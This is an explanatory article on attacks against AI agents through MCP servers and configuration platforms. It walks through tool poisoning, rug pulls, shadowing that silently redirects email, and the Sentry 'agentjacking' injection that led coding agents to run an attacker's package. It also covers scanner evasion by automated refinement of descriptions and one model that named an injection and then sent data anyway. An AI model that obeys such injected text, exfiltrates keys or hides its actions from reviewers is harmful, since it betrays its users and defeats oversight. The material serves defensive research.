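# Attacks on MCP servers and configuration platforms used by AI agents

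## How AI agents connect to tools, and what each part trusts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. The model alone only reads and writes text. To open a file, query a database or send an email, it needs other software that takes a request the model has written, carries it out and returns the result as text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this connecting software, and *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls it the de facto standard. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers developed MCP at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the company released it in November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025. A common standard saves the maker of each AI application from having to write a separate connector for each outside service.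 For example, a single MCP connector for a bug tracker works in every application that supports MCP.

Adoption of MCP has been fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. Total downloads have passed 5 billion, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. These counts cover the kits for Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so the counts are better evidence of growth than of how many people use MCP. Actual use has also grown. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*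 (2026), which gives no absolute number. Claude's own directory listed over 950 MCP servers in July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### Host, client and server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three parts of MCP. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools and data, such as a bug tracker search. The client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server. Someone who has connected a bug tracker, a calendar and a folder of files therefore has one host, three clients and three servers.

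The maintainers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", so they assigned the difficult work to the host. The host keeps the full conversation, obtains the user's consent, enforces security policy and decides what each server can see. Server developers can ignore nearly all of this, which is a large part of why so many servers exist. It also means that security depends heavily on how carefully developers build the hosts.

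Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists two standard transports for exchanging messages between client and server. In the STDIO transport (short for "standard input/output"), the client starts the server as a local program and the two exchange lines of text, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* describes. In the HTTP transport, the server runs at a web address, often on another company's machines, and the client sends it each message as a web request. The messages mean the same thing in both transports, but the security risks are quite different. A local server normally runs with all of the user's permissions on their own computer, while a remote server may be reachable by other people.

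The host finds its servers in a configuration file. Each entry gives either the address of a remote server or the program and arguments that start a local one. The sample entry in the Model Context Protocol setup guide has the Claude desktop application start a file server with `npx`, a utility that fetches a package from a public registry and runs it. The entry also lists the folders that the server may open. This configuration file, `claude_desktop_config.json`, is stored with the user's application data. Anthropic says that its coding agent, Claude Code, keeps a user's private entries in a file in the home directory and a project's entries in `.mcp.json`, which is stored with the project's code and copied along with it.

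Most servers also need a key, a secret string that a program sends to a service in place of a password. A local server usually reads its key from the environment, a set of named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Anthropic provides an option to set those values when a user adds a server. The key often ends up in the same file as the command that starts the server.

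### One request, from configuration to answer

Suppose a developer types "summarise my open bug reports" into a coding agent connected to a bug-tracker server. Handling the request takes a few seconds and depends on five trust assumptions, meaning things the system relies on without checking.

The host has already read its configuration, started the bug-tracker server or noted its address, and supplied the key. The server entry need not enter the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it generates its next words. But configuration also includes instruction files, in which developers tell the agent how to work on a project, and their text does enter the context, typically ahead of the user's question. The host assumes that *the owner wrote the configuration*. That is reasonable for a file in the user's home directory, but much less so for one that arrived with a project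 from the internet. Anthropic documents a "pending approval" state in Claude Code, which holds a project's server until the user accepts it, though the user may not know where the entry came from.

Next the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of the tools it offers. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool on the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. It may also have annotations, which are short hints, such as that the tool only reads data or can destroy something. The bug tracker's list might contain a tool named `list_issues`, a description saying that it returns the bug reports assigned to a given person, and a schema with a field for "open" or "closed". The host places the names, descriptions and schemas in the model's context, so the model now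 has the project's instructions, the server author's account of the tools and the developer's question, all as text.

At this step the model relies on *the server's descriptions being honest*. A conventional program doesn't read the documentation of the functions it calls, but here the model uses that documentation to choose which function to run. Shen and colleagues point out that the description is unconstrained free text, so anyone who can write to it can influence the model's decisions without changing the program logic. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, makes the same observation and adds that the model treats the description as trusted context.

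The specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a tool labeled read-only can still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This rule helps a client that would otherwise skip its confirmation prompt for any tool with that label, but it does little about tool descriptions. A client can ignore an annotation, but it can hardly withhold a description, because the model reads descriptions to choose among tools.

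The developer approved this server earlier, probably once, when installing it. In the same post, the maintainers acknowledge that most clients treat installation as the signal of trust and make no finer distinction. The host then trusts that *an approved server stays the same*, but nothing in the protocol guarantees this. The server's list of tools may change over time. In the specification's message flow, the server announces a change and the client fetches the new list, with no step for the user to approve the change. Shen and colleagues note that MCP has no mandatory signing or version pinning for tool definitions, so a server that passes an audit today can behave differently tomorrow. Security researchers call a hostile change like this a rug pull.

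Most changes are harmless, and easy updating is much of the appeal of a remote server, because its operator can fix a fault once for every user. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta of server-supplied "skills", which are written guidance on how to carry out longer jobs with the server's tools. The skills update along with the server, so users have nothing separate to install. This also means more of the server author's text can reach the model, and can change later, under the original approval.

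Using the list, the model writes a call with the name `list_issues` and the argument "open". The host may show the call to the developer before the client sends it. The specification recommends this because the arguments can reveal that private data is about to leave, and it also recommends that a person always be able to refuse the call. Both rules use "should", which marks a recommendation in technical standards, rather than "must", which marks a requirement. The client then sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request, and the server uses its key to query the bug tracker.

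Before it does so, somebody's code ought to settle whether this caller may have this data. With STDIO the question hardly arises, because the caller is the client that started the program. A server at a web address can receive calls from anyone who finds the address. The specification obliges servers to have proper access controls, but the formal authorization scheme was optional in the March 2025 revision, a copy of which is in *Model Context Protocol in OCaml*. An operator who leaves such checks out is assuming that *whoever can reach a server or gateway may use it*. (A gateway is a service that stands between agents and the models or tools they use.)

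The same assumption can also occur on a smaller scale, even when a server has identified the caller. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server that needs to keep information between calls now gives the model an identifier, such as a shopping cart number, and the model passes it back on the next call. As the Agentic AI Foundation warns, presenting the identifier does not prove that an agent may use the cart, so the server has to check ownership on every call.

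A program that skips this kind of check can become a confused deputy, which means that someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks the program into using its own authority to do it for them. For example, a company's bug-tracker server might hold an administrator's key, and a contractor with access to one project might ask the agent for the unfixed security bugs of another. The server passes the request to the tracker, which accepts the administrator's key and returns all of the bugs. The contractor gets them without stealing the key, and each program works as its author built it to.

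The client receives the server's reply, and the host adds it to the model's context. Here the reply consists of bug titles, descriptions and comments, some of them written by strangers if the project is public. The host is designed on the assumption that *what a tool returns is data, not instructions*. That would be safe enough for a conventional program, which would only display the comments, but a language model receives both instructions and data as text. According to the maintainers' March post, models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

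Attackers exploit this weakness through prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a user asks an assistant to list tomorrow's meetings, and an invitation from a stranger contains a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to collect the user's recent emails and send them to an outside address. A model that obeys will read and send mail using tools the user gave it. The agent is then also a confused deputy, because it uses its access to the mailbox on behalf of an attacker who has none. The maintainers' post cites researchers who mounted a similar attack with a malicious Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. When the attacker puts the text in a tool's description or other metadata instead, the technique is called tool poisoning.

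The MCP specification recommends that clients validate what a tool returns before the model sees it, and a tool can declare an output schema to validate against. The schema describes the structure of the data, so a client can use it to catch a missing field or a word where a number belongs. Schema validation won't catch a hostile sentence in a comment field, because that field may legitimately contain any sentence.

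If the bug reports are enough, the model writes its summary and the host displays it. Otherwise the model writes another tool call and the process repeats, often several times. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a request for help preparing for a meeting may involve a calendar, Slack messages, emails and documents in Google Drive. Every result stays in the same context as the tool descriptions and the project's instructions, and the model has no reliable way to tell which sources have the authority to instruct it.

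The maintainers designed MCP so that a server can neither read the whole conversation nor see into other servers. This keeps a calendar server from reading the bug tracker directly, but text from the calendar can still affect what the model asks of the bug tracker, because the model handles both in the same context. In the maintainers' example, whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the agent can do in the same session.

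MCP is less to blame for these risks than the term "MCP security" might suggest. Its maintainers argue that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted power to run commands leak data, whether its tools came through MCP or from the host's maker. They concede that MCP makes risky combinations easier to assemble, since users routinely mix tools from several servers. This division of blame seems fair, but the concession is a big one, because the standard was meant to make tools easy to combine, and hundreds of millions of downloads a month suggest that it worked.

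### Configuration platforms as targets

The setup described so far involves one developer with a few files. In a larger organisation, the settings tend to come from shared systems. A configuration platform is any system that stores or distributes the settings that determine which tools, keys and instructions an agent gets. These platforms vary widely in age and size.

The project settings files already described are the smallest kind of configuration platform. They count as one because they distribute the same server entries and agent instructions to everyone who copies the project.

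A gateway is a separate service that, as Yang and colleagues describe it, puts many model providers behind a single address, so a company's programs need only one connection. To do this, it usually stores the keys for all of the providers. Many gateways also handle tools and can determine which ones are visible to an agent. In a workflow builder such as Dify, LangFlow or Flowise, people build an agent on a web page by choosing a model, connecting it to tools and entering the keys. The platform then runs the agent.

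Central configuration services are older than any of these and originally had nothing to do with AI. They hold the settings for many programs and push changes to the machines that run them, so an administrator can change a database address on a thousand servers without logging in to each. When some of those programs are agents, or supply agents with tools, the service becomes part of the agents' configuration too, though perhaps nobody has thought of it that way.

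The most obvious reason to attack these systems is to steal the keys they hold. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, has an entry for the theft of agent configuration files. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* lists among their contents the tools an agent can use, its credentials for outside services and its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever set it up. An attacker can use the credentials at once and the rest to learn how the system is laid out. Yang and colleagues describe how an organisation can accidentally serve a configuration file over the web, letting strangers see which model providers it uses and take the keys to its accounts. They can then run up charges in its name and trace its internal AI systems. Breaking into a gateway can expose every key that the organisation's agents use, whereas a laptop might hold the keys to only a handful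 of services.

Gateways also attract attackers because of their reach. A stolen key opens one account, but someone who controls a gateway can read what all its users ask and alter what comes back. Yang and colleagues point out that malicious code in a popular gateway library, a package people use to build or run gateways, ends up in the path of every request. Anthropic now lets an administrator authorize a connector once for a whole organisation, and employees inherit it through their existing groups and find it connected when they first log in. This saves a great deal of work, but an intruder with the administrator's account could also use it to authorize a connector for everyone at once.

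Permission to edit an agent's configuration can also let someone run commands, which permission to change a setting doesn't allow in most software. The entry for a local server names a program to start, so whoever can edit the entry can choose what runs on each machine that reads it. If the agent already has a tool for running commands, changing its instructions may be enough. Some workflow builders include blocks that execute code, and Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds such a builder without a login can run arbitrary code on the machine that hosts it.

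Central control can still be useful, because a gateway that sees every call can also refuse some of them. GitHub, in an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, runs the MCP server for its automated workflows in read-only mode, sends any changes through a separate job with its own permissions, and uses an allow-list at the gateway to decide which tools an agent can see. The July 2026 revision makes such filtering easier because it puts the tool's name in the header of each web request, so a gateway can act on it without unpacking the message. A company whose fifty developers each keep their own keys and servers has no comparable place to filter calls. But central control is only worthwhile if the central system is much harder to break into than the developers' laptops. Yang and colleagues found that much of this software is young, changes quickly and runs outside hardened production environments,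 often managed by individuals or small teams with limited security expertise.

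## Poisoned tool descriptions tested on 12 frameworks and 18 models

A host puts every tool's description into the model's context, along with any instructions that the server's author has hidden in it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed how an attacker could use this and named the technique tool poisoning. The attack breaks the assumption that the server's descriptions are honest.

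Invariant Labs, a company that builds security software for agents, tried the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Its malicious server offered a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a free-text note. The tool's description contained a hidden instruction to fill the note with the contents of the user's Cursor MCP configuration file, which often contains keys for other servers, and a file containing the user's private key for logging in to remote machines. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers.

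Cursor asked for confirmation before the call, but its dialog showed only a simplified summary. Even the expanded view left out the stolen key, so the user saw just a request to add two numbers.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack it calls shadowing, which worked without the agent ever calling the malicious tool. Cursor was connected to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious server with an addition tool, whose description now contained a false rule about how email worked. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead. The agent did not mention the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the email tool call.

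The Model Context Protocol defines the description field as a "human-readable" account of what a tool does. In practice, the model reads the full description, but users see at most a summary.

Tool poisoning adds little to a malicious local server, which can open the same files itself. It is more useful to the operator of a remote server, who would normally see only the calls to that server's own tools. It also helps an attacker who wants something that only another server can reach, such as the mailbox in the second experiment.

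In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) published the first large set of measurements of how often poisoned tool descriptions work. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases. In each case they added a poisoned tool to a server's real ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tool call it generated. They counted an attack as successful if the model generated a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the attacker's instruction. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful attacks didn't affect which tool the model chose but changed one of the tool's arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

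Models almost never refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. Wang and colleagues think this is because safety training targets harmful content, and the words "read this file" are harmless. They also found that more capable models were often easier to fool, presumably because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning mode in the small Qwen3-8b model, for example, raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

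A model does not simply obey whatever a tool description contains. Wang and colleagues took malicious commands from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for instructions hidden in tool *results*, and moved them into tool descriptions. The success rate on Qwen3-8b fell to almost zero. A bare command in one description competes with many other definitions, and nothing connects it to the user's request.

### Running the attack through real frameworks

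Wang and colleagues' test ended when the model proposed a call, so it did not show whether the call would have gone through or whether the software around the model might have stopped it. Much of that software consists of agent frameworks, which are libraries that developers use to build their own agents. A framework runs the agent's loop, connects to MCP servers and passes the list of tools to the model.

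Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested both points in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They chose eleven frameworks with more than 500,000 downloads a month, from LangChain, which has 126 million, to DSPy. A twelfth configuration called OpenAI's API directly, without a framework. Between 22 and 24 July 2026, they ran all 9,720 combinations, or cells, of these 12 configurations, 18 models from nine providers and 45 attack scenarios.

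In each cell, the agent had two MCP servers. The legitimate one could read, write and list files and exchange data with web addresses. The malicious one supplied the poisoned text, which was in a tool description in 26 of the 45 scenarios. The researchers planted a fake secret in the agent's working folder, set up a small web server (the canary) to stand in for the attacker's machine, and then gave the agent a harmless task.

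A cell counted as vulnerable if either of two automatic checks was positive. The first searched the tool calls the agent had sent for the canary's address, the secret or access to the planted file. The second searched the canary's log for a request that arrived during the run. Shaikh and Montaruli also reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed verdict, and ultimately agreed with the automatic checks.

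Of the 9,215 cells with a verdict, 2,113 were vulnerable, an attack success rate of 22.9%. The other 505 cells ended in an error or never ran. The errors have little effect on the overall rate, which would be 22.4% if all of them counted as resistance and 24.9% if all of them counted as successful attacks.

The definition of "vulnerable" matters much more. The canary received the secret in only 255 cells, or 2.8% of those with a verdict. In another 487, the agent contacted the canary without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371 vulnerable cells, the agent did something the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the canary.

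The 2.8% figure probably underestimates theft. In 1,067 of those 1,371 cells, the agent put the canary's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. These tools were dummies that recorded the call and returned a fixed answer, but a real attacker running the server would have received whatever the arguments contained. If all those calls had carried the secret, the theft rate would have been 14.3%, so the real figure is probably between 2.8% and 14.3%. In 290 of the remaining 304 cells, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing.

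### Differences between models

Rates for individual models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 (2 of 465 cells were vulnerable) to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro (245 of 493). The rate was 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was close to the rates of two older Claude models. DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 were all at about 44%.

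Shaikh and Montaruli excluded 68 of Fable 5's cells as errors because the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model wrote anything. Counting all of Fable 5's errors as vulnerable would raise its rate from 0.4% to 13.5%, but 0.4% seems fairer because a filter that blocks an attack is a protection. Some of the low rate may therefore be due to the filter, which is outside the model.

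Anthropic's newer and larger models did better than its older and smaller ones, but Mistral's did worse. Mistral Large 2 was at 21.6%, while its much larger successor was at 43.7%. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a provider's investment in alignment predicts resistance better than a model's size or age does. This is plausible, but they had no measure of investment to test it.

Opus 4.8 issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description, far more than the few refusals Wang and colleagues saw a year earlier. But in 4 of Sonnet 5's 10 vulnerable cells, the model wrote that it was looking at a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. These are only 4 cells out of 527, but they matter for anyone who monitors agents by reading what the model writes, because the text looked safe just before the model sent the data.

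Some of the low rates may not reflect resistance to the attacks. DeepSeek-R1 was at 3.6% here, but at 70.9% in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Stricter counting can hardly explain a gap that large, because Shaikh and Montaruli also counted calls that never reached the canary. They did not measure whether each agent could complete its task without an attack, so a model that rarely manages to call any tool would look very safe in their matrix. That could explain R1's low rate, though the model may also just have reacted differently to the new scenarios.

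The scenarios derive from published techniques and were the same for every model, so a model might resist them because its developer trained it on similar text, as Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge. An attacker who writes a new attack and revises it until it works could do better than 0.4% against Fable 5, but the matrix doesn't show how much better. Each run was a single exchange with the user, so the tests didn't cover attacks that build up slowly. The ranking will date quickly because it includes no model released after July 2026. It also includes no Gemini model; Google's only entry is the open model Gemma 3.

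### What the frameworks contributed

Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all eleven frameworks and found that none inspects tool descriptions. They located where each framework passes the server's text on unchanged. None looks for instructions or embedded web addresses, limits the length, or compares a description with the version it last received.

The rates fit this. Nine of the twelve configurations have rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, including the plain OpenAI interface, which uses no framework, at 25.3%. If the other eight were filtering out attacks, the plain interface should do clearly worse than they do, but its rate is similar to theirs.

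Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that all the resistance they observed comes from the models. But averages over 18 models can hide differences between frameworks that matter to a developer, who usually picks one model and one framework. For a given model, the gap between the best and worst of those nine configurations had a median of 10.2 percentage points. Much of that may be chance. When the researchers repeated the whole matrix, 6.5% of the cells came out differently, and by a rough calculation, that much randomness would produce a gap of about 8 points among nine identical frameworks. But for Llama 4 Maverick the gap was 36.5 points, far too wide for chance. So the framework does matter for some models, even if no framework's developers intended it to.

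Three configurations fell outside the cluster, all by accident of design:

- **Pydantic AI**, at 16.6%, refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so registration failed and 250 cells counted as resistant before any model had seen the attack. Without those cells the rate is 25.0%, the same as everyone else's.
- **AG2**, at 4.6%, rarely completes the outgoing call that a poisoned description asks for, so the canary never heard from it. The model still writes the malicious call. With a different way of connecting tools, AG2 would probably send it.
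- **smolagents**, at 34.4%, has the model write program code and presents each tool as a piece of Python with its documentation attached. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that this gets around safety training that used more conventional tool definitions.

An attacker can get past Pydantic AI's check by choosing an unused name. The check is still worth having, since a second tool with a trusted tool's name is usually a sign of trouble. It may also be less unusual than the results suggest, because five of the other frameworks either fail or drop one definition when names collide. For those five, the researchers wrote code that merged the two lists and kept the malicious version. They needed some rule to keep the test running, but this one favoured the attacker. AG2 seldom completes outgoing calls, so it may be bad at legitimate ones too. Without a test of ordinary tasks, there is no way to know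 how much usefulness it gives up for safety.

### Why other studies report higher rates

Other studies of tool poisoning report much higher rates. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a rate of nearly 100% for GPT-4o from *When the Manual Lies* (2026) by Liu and colleagues. The highest rate among the studies compared below is 84.2%, but those studies count different things.

| Study | What it tested | What counts as success | Result |
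|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 model settings | The model proposes a legitimate tool call that carries out the attack | 36.5% on average, 72.8% at most |
| Li and colleagues | 12 model settings, with automatically refined descriptions | The model proposes a call to the powerful tool the attacker has chosen | 53% on average, 84.2% at most |
| Huang and colleagues | 7 client applications, 4 attacks | The attack completes without detection | 5 of 28 pairs |
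| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models in 12 configurations | The agent sends a call the attacker wanted, or contacts the attacker's address | 22.9% on average, 49.7% at most for one model |

The 84.2% comes from *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which automates the writing of poisoned descriptions. One model drafts a description, a second checks whether it looks malicious, a third tests whether it works, and the first revises it using their feedback. On the 548 cases from the earlier benchmark in which the poisoned tool itself is never used, the refined descriptions succeeded about 53% of the time on average, against 37% for the handwritten ones in the same set-up.

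The 84.2% comes from a single run on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model and the one whose baseline looks strangest. Li and colleagues measured 48.2% for the handwritten attacks on it, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 1.2% for the same type of case. The two baselines are much closer for most of the other models. They differ by only about three points for o1-mini, so its 82.9% is safer to quote, and it is almost as alarming. The size of the improvement is more useful than either figure because it gives some idea of what fixed, published scenarios miss.

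Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven clients that people install as finished applications. In November 2025 they tried four attacks on each: stealing files, logging the user's activity, creating a deceptive link and running a remote script. Of the 28 pairs of client and attack, 5 were unsafe, 7 partly safe and 16 safe. Cursor failed all four tests, one of which used a near copy of the addition tool that Invariant Labs had demonstrated on Cursor seven months earlier.

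Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, which seems to contradict Shaikh and Montaruli. Their evidence is weak. Most of the clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor, which did worst, ran a default mix of models, so the test can't separate Cursor's faults from those of its models. Huang and colleagues also report that several of the "safe" results were refusals by the model. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, which could not produce a clickable link in this test. In the remote-script test, Cursor and the coding assistant Cline ran the script when explicitly told to.

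The study is better evidence about the safeguards that clients lack. Five of the seven clients did not check a tool's description when the tool was registered, and the other two checked it only partly. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed a call's arguments before approval, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so they could approve a call without seeing that it contained a stolen password.

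Rates also depend on how a study classifies outcomes. Wang and colleagues count it as a failure for the attacker when the model calls the poisoned tool itself, because this isn't stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, although the attacker had still steered the agent in each one. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that an MCP security test can be fully reproducible and still report an outcome that its own labels partly define. Shaikh and Montaruli's matrix has a similar problem with its scenario names. Four scenarios have names such as "streaming injection" and "notification injection", but each one only tests a description that *mentions* streaming or notifications, so the 22.5% for streaming injection doesn't measure how safe streaming is.

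### Scanning descriptions before the model reads them

If models are unreliable and frameworks don't check tool descriptions, an obvious remedy is to scan each description when a server registers its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that flags a description if it contains phrases typical of instructions, contains encoded text or is longer than 500 characters. They ran it on their own 45 scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public servers.

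The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 honest descriptions (7.2%). The search for instruction phrases accounted for every detection, and the other two checks added only false alarms. Some of the 25 missed scenarios deliver their text outside the description, where no description scanner could find it. Others present the instruction as company policy, write it in another language or hide it in invisible characters. Missing the invisible characters matters little, since those attacks never worked on any model in 209 attempts. Missing foreign-language instructions is more serious, because those presented as compliance rules succeeded 66.0% of the time.

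At these rates, most of the scanner's flags would be false alarms if malicious descriptions are rare, as they presumably are. Suppose a company scans 1,000 descriptions, 10 of them malicious. The scanner catches about 4 of the 10 and misses the other 6. It also wrongly flags about 71 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 17 is correct.

A security team that approves tools for a whole company could accept that false alarm rate, because reading 75 descriptions is much less work than reading 1,000. An individual developer who sees sixteen false alarms for every real one will soon stop reading them. Better patterns would help a little, but six of the nine false alarms came from legitimate descriptions that tell the model to use a neighbouring tool instead. Such instructions are sometimes necessary, and a scanner that looks only at wording will struggle to tell them from an attacker's.

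Attackers can also test their text against the scanner first, as Li and colleagues did by including a detector in their drafting loop. With o1-mini as the judging model, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scanner caught 17.2% of the handwritten descriptions but only 1.0% of the refined ones. A second detector's rate fell from 77.4% to 31.4%. Scanning takes little effort and stops the crudest attacks, so it is worth doing, but it can't be the only defence.

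### Who should check the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. They call the result an "accountability vacuum". Only one report, sent to the German company deepset, was about tool poisoning itself. The others covered related weaknesses, so the five rejections are weaker evidence about poisoned descriptions than they first appear. The reasons given are still informative, though some are more convincing than others.

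The maintainers of MCP's software development kit received a report about rug pulls, in which a server changes its tools after approval. They replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls", and that a notification the attacker controls is no protection. They are right about the notification, and their reply fits MCP's design, which makes the host responsible for security. But review only works if the reviewer can see the call, and the dialogs that Invariant Labs and Huang and colleagues examined hid the part the reviewer needed to see.

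LangChain's maintainers rejected two reports. The first was about whether data from a server is authentic. They answered that the library should pass information on exactly as the server supplies it and is not the place for validation. This is partly reasonable, because a general-purpose library can't know which instructions a developer wants, and validation could easily break legitimate tools, as the scanner's false alarms show. But LangChain could still offer developers an optional check with little effort. The second report said that the library silently skips checking a call's arguments against the tool's input schema, and the maintainers replied that it was working as intended. Enforcing the schema would do little against a malicious server, because the server writes the schema, but developers might reasonably expect the check to happen.

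Microsoft rejected a report about its AutoGen framework, which was not in the matrix (AG2 is a separate community version). Microsoft said an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. This argument is strong for a local server, because whoever controls one can already run programs on the user's machine. It is much weaker for a remote server. Someone who controls a currency converter should not be able to access the user's mailbox, but tool poisoning can make that possible.

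The AutoGen documentation says that servers are trusted, but Microsoft's security staff give customers different advice. Their June guidance (Microsoft, 2026) tells customers to treat tool descriptions as system prompts, review every change to the descriptions used by critical agents, and inspect descriptions for commands that don't belong in documentation. The two positions are compatible if "trusted" means that the customer has done all this work, but a developer reading the AutoGen documentation could easily think that no work is needed.

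deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, called the behaviour a matter of trusted configuration and said that users should vet MCP servers as they would any other outside service. It did promise to make this clearer in its documentation. The comparison leaves out what is new about MCP. A company that connects its accounting program to an outside currency service needs to worry about wrong exchange rates, but the service's documentation cannot make the accounting program open other files. An agent reads the documentation and may act on it.

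Together, the replies leave the job of checking tool descriptions to whoever builds the final application. That position is coherent, but many of these builders chose a framework to avoid dealing with MCP's details, and the framework neither checks the descriptions nor gives them a tool for checking them.

Shaikh and Montaruli also want the protocol to include a field that marks text as either description or instruction, but a malicious server could mislabel its text. MCP's designers had the same argument about annotations, when co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what a client could do with a flag it had no reason to trust (Model Context Protocol recounts the exchange). Pinning records an approved description so that the client can detect any change. This does not require trusting the server, but it does not protect against a description that was malicious from the start.

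Checks on the call itself are harder to evade with a persuasive tool description. In the email experiment, the user had named the recipient, so a client that compared the request with the outgoing call would have caught the wrong address however the attacker had worded the description. Wang and colleagues propose a check of this kind. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that data can't leave. Blocking unknown addresses would have blocked the canary, but it would not have stopped the 1,067 calls to the malicious server's own tools, because the user had approved that server and the agent has to reach it. Stopping those calls requires software that inspects the arguments before they leave, such as the data-loss filters Microsoft recommends, or a person who reads them in full.

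## Instructions planted in the data a trusted server returns

An honest server with accurate tool descriptions can still deliver an attack, because much of what it returns is text that strangers wrote. On 9 June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that specialises in protecting AI agents, published an example it named "agentjacking". Its *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how one false error report led coding agents to run an attacker's program on developers' own computers. The attack breaks the assumption that tools return data rather than instructions.

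### How a false error report reaches the agent

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. When a checkout button fails in a shopper's browser, for example, code on the web page sends Sentry a report for the shop's developers to read. To do this, the page needs a key called a Data Source Name (DSN). Any visitor can read the page's code, so the key can't be secret. Sentry therefore lets anyone with the key submit reports but not read them, and documents it as safe to publish. This was a sensible design when only people read the reports, because a stranger who copied the key could do little more than waste a developer's time with invented errors.

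Sentry also has an MCP server that lets coding agents look up a project's errors. Tenet's researchers used a public key to submit an error containing a fake "Resolution" written to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open errors, the server returned this text with the rest of the report. Agents including Claude Code and Cursor treated it as genuine guidance and ran the command it contained. The command downloaded a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and ran it with the developer's full permissions. Such a package can collect cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials and send them to the attacker.

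This made the agent a confused deputy. The attacker didn't break into anything, and every program in the chain had permission to do what it did. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, firewalls and software that monitors computers for malicious behaviour missed the attack, presumably because a coding agent installing a package looks normal. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore it.

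Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys, and more than 100 agents acted on the injected errors in what it calls controlled testing. These two numbers can't be used to calculate a success rate, because an organisation with an exposed key may not have connected an agent to Sentry. Callahan (2026) reports an 85% success rate in *Agentjacking*, but it is for a single attack that Tenet designed to work, so it isn't comparable with averages over dozens of scenarios, such as those for tool poisoning. The results from the 100-plus agents are more persuasive because the agents belonged to real organisations, ranging from independent developers to Fortune 500 companies. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, it is unclear whether anyone has used the attack outside testing.

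### How Sentry and Anthropic responded

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Forkast reports that by 12 June Sentry had deployed a filter for one specific string of text, but declined to make a deeper change to its platform, which it called "technically not defensible". According to CPO Magazine, Sentry suggested placing a defence in middleware, software that sits between the model and its tools.

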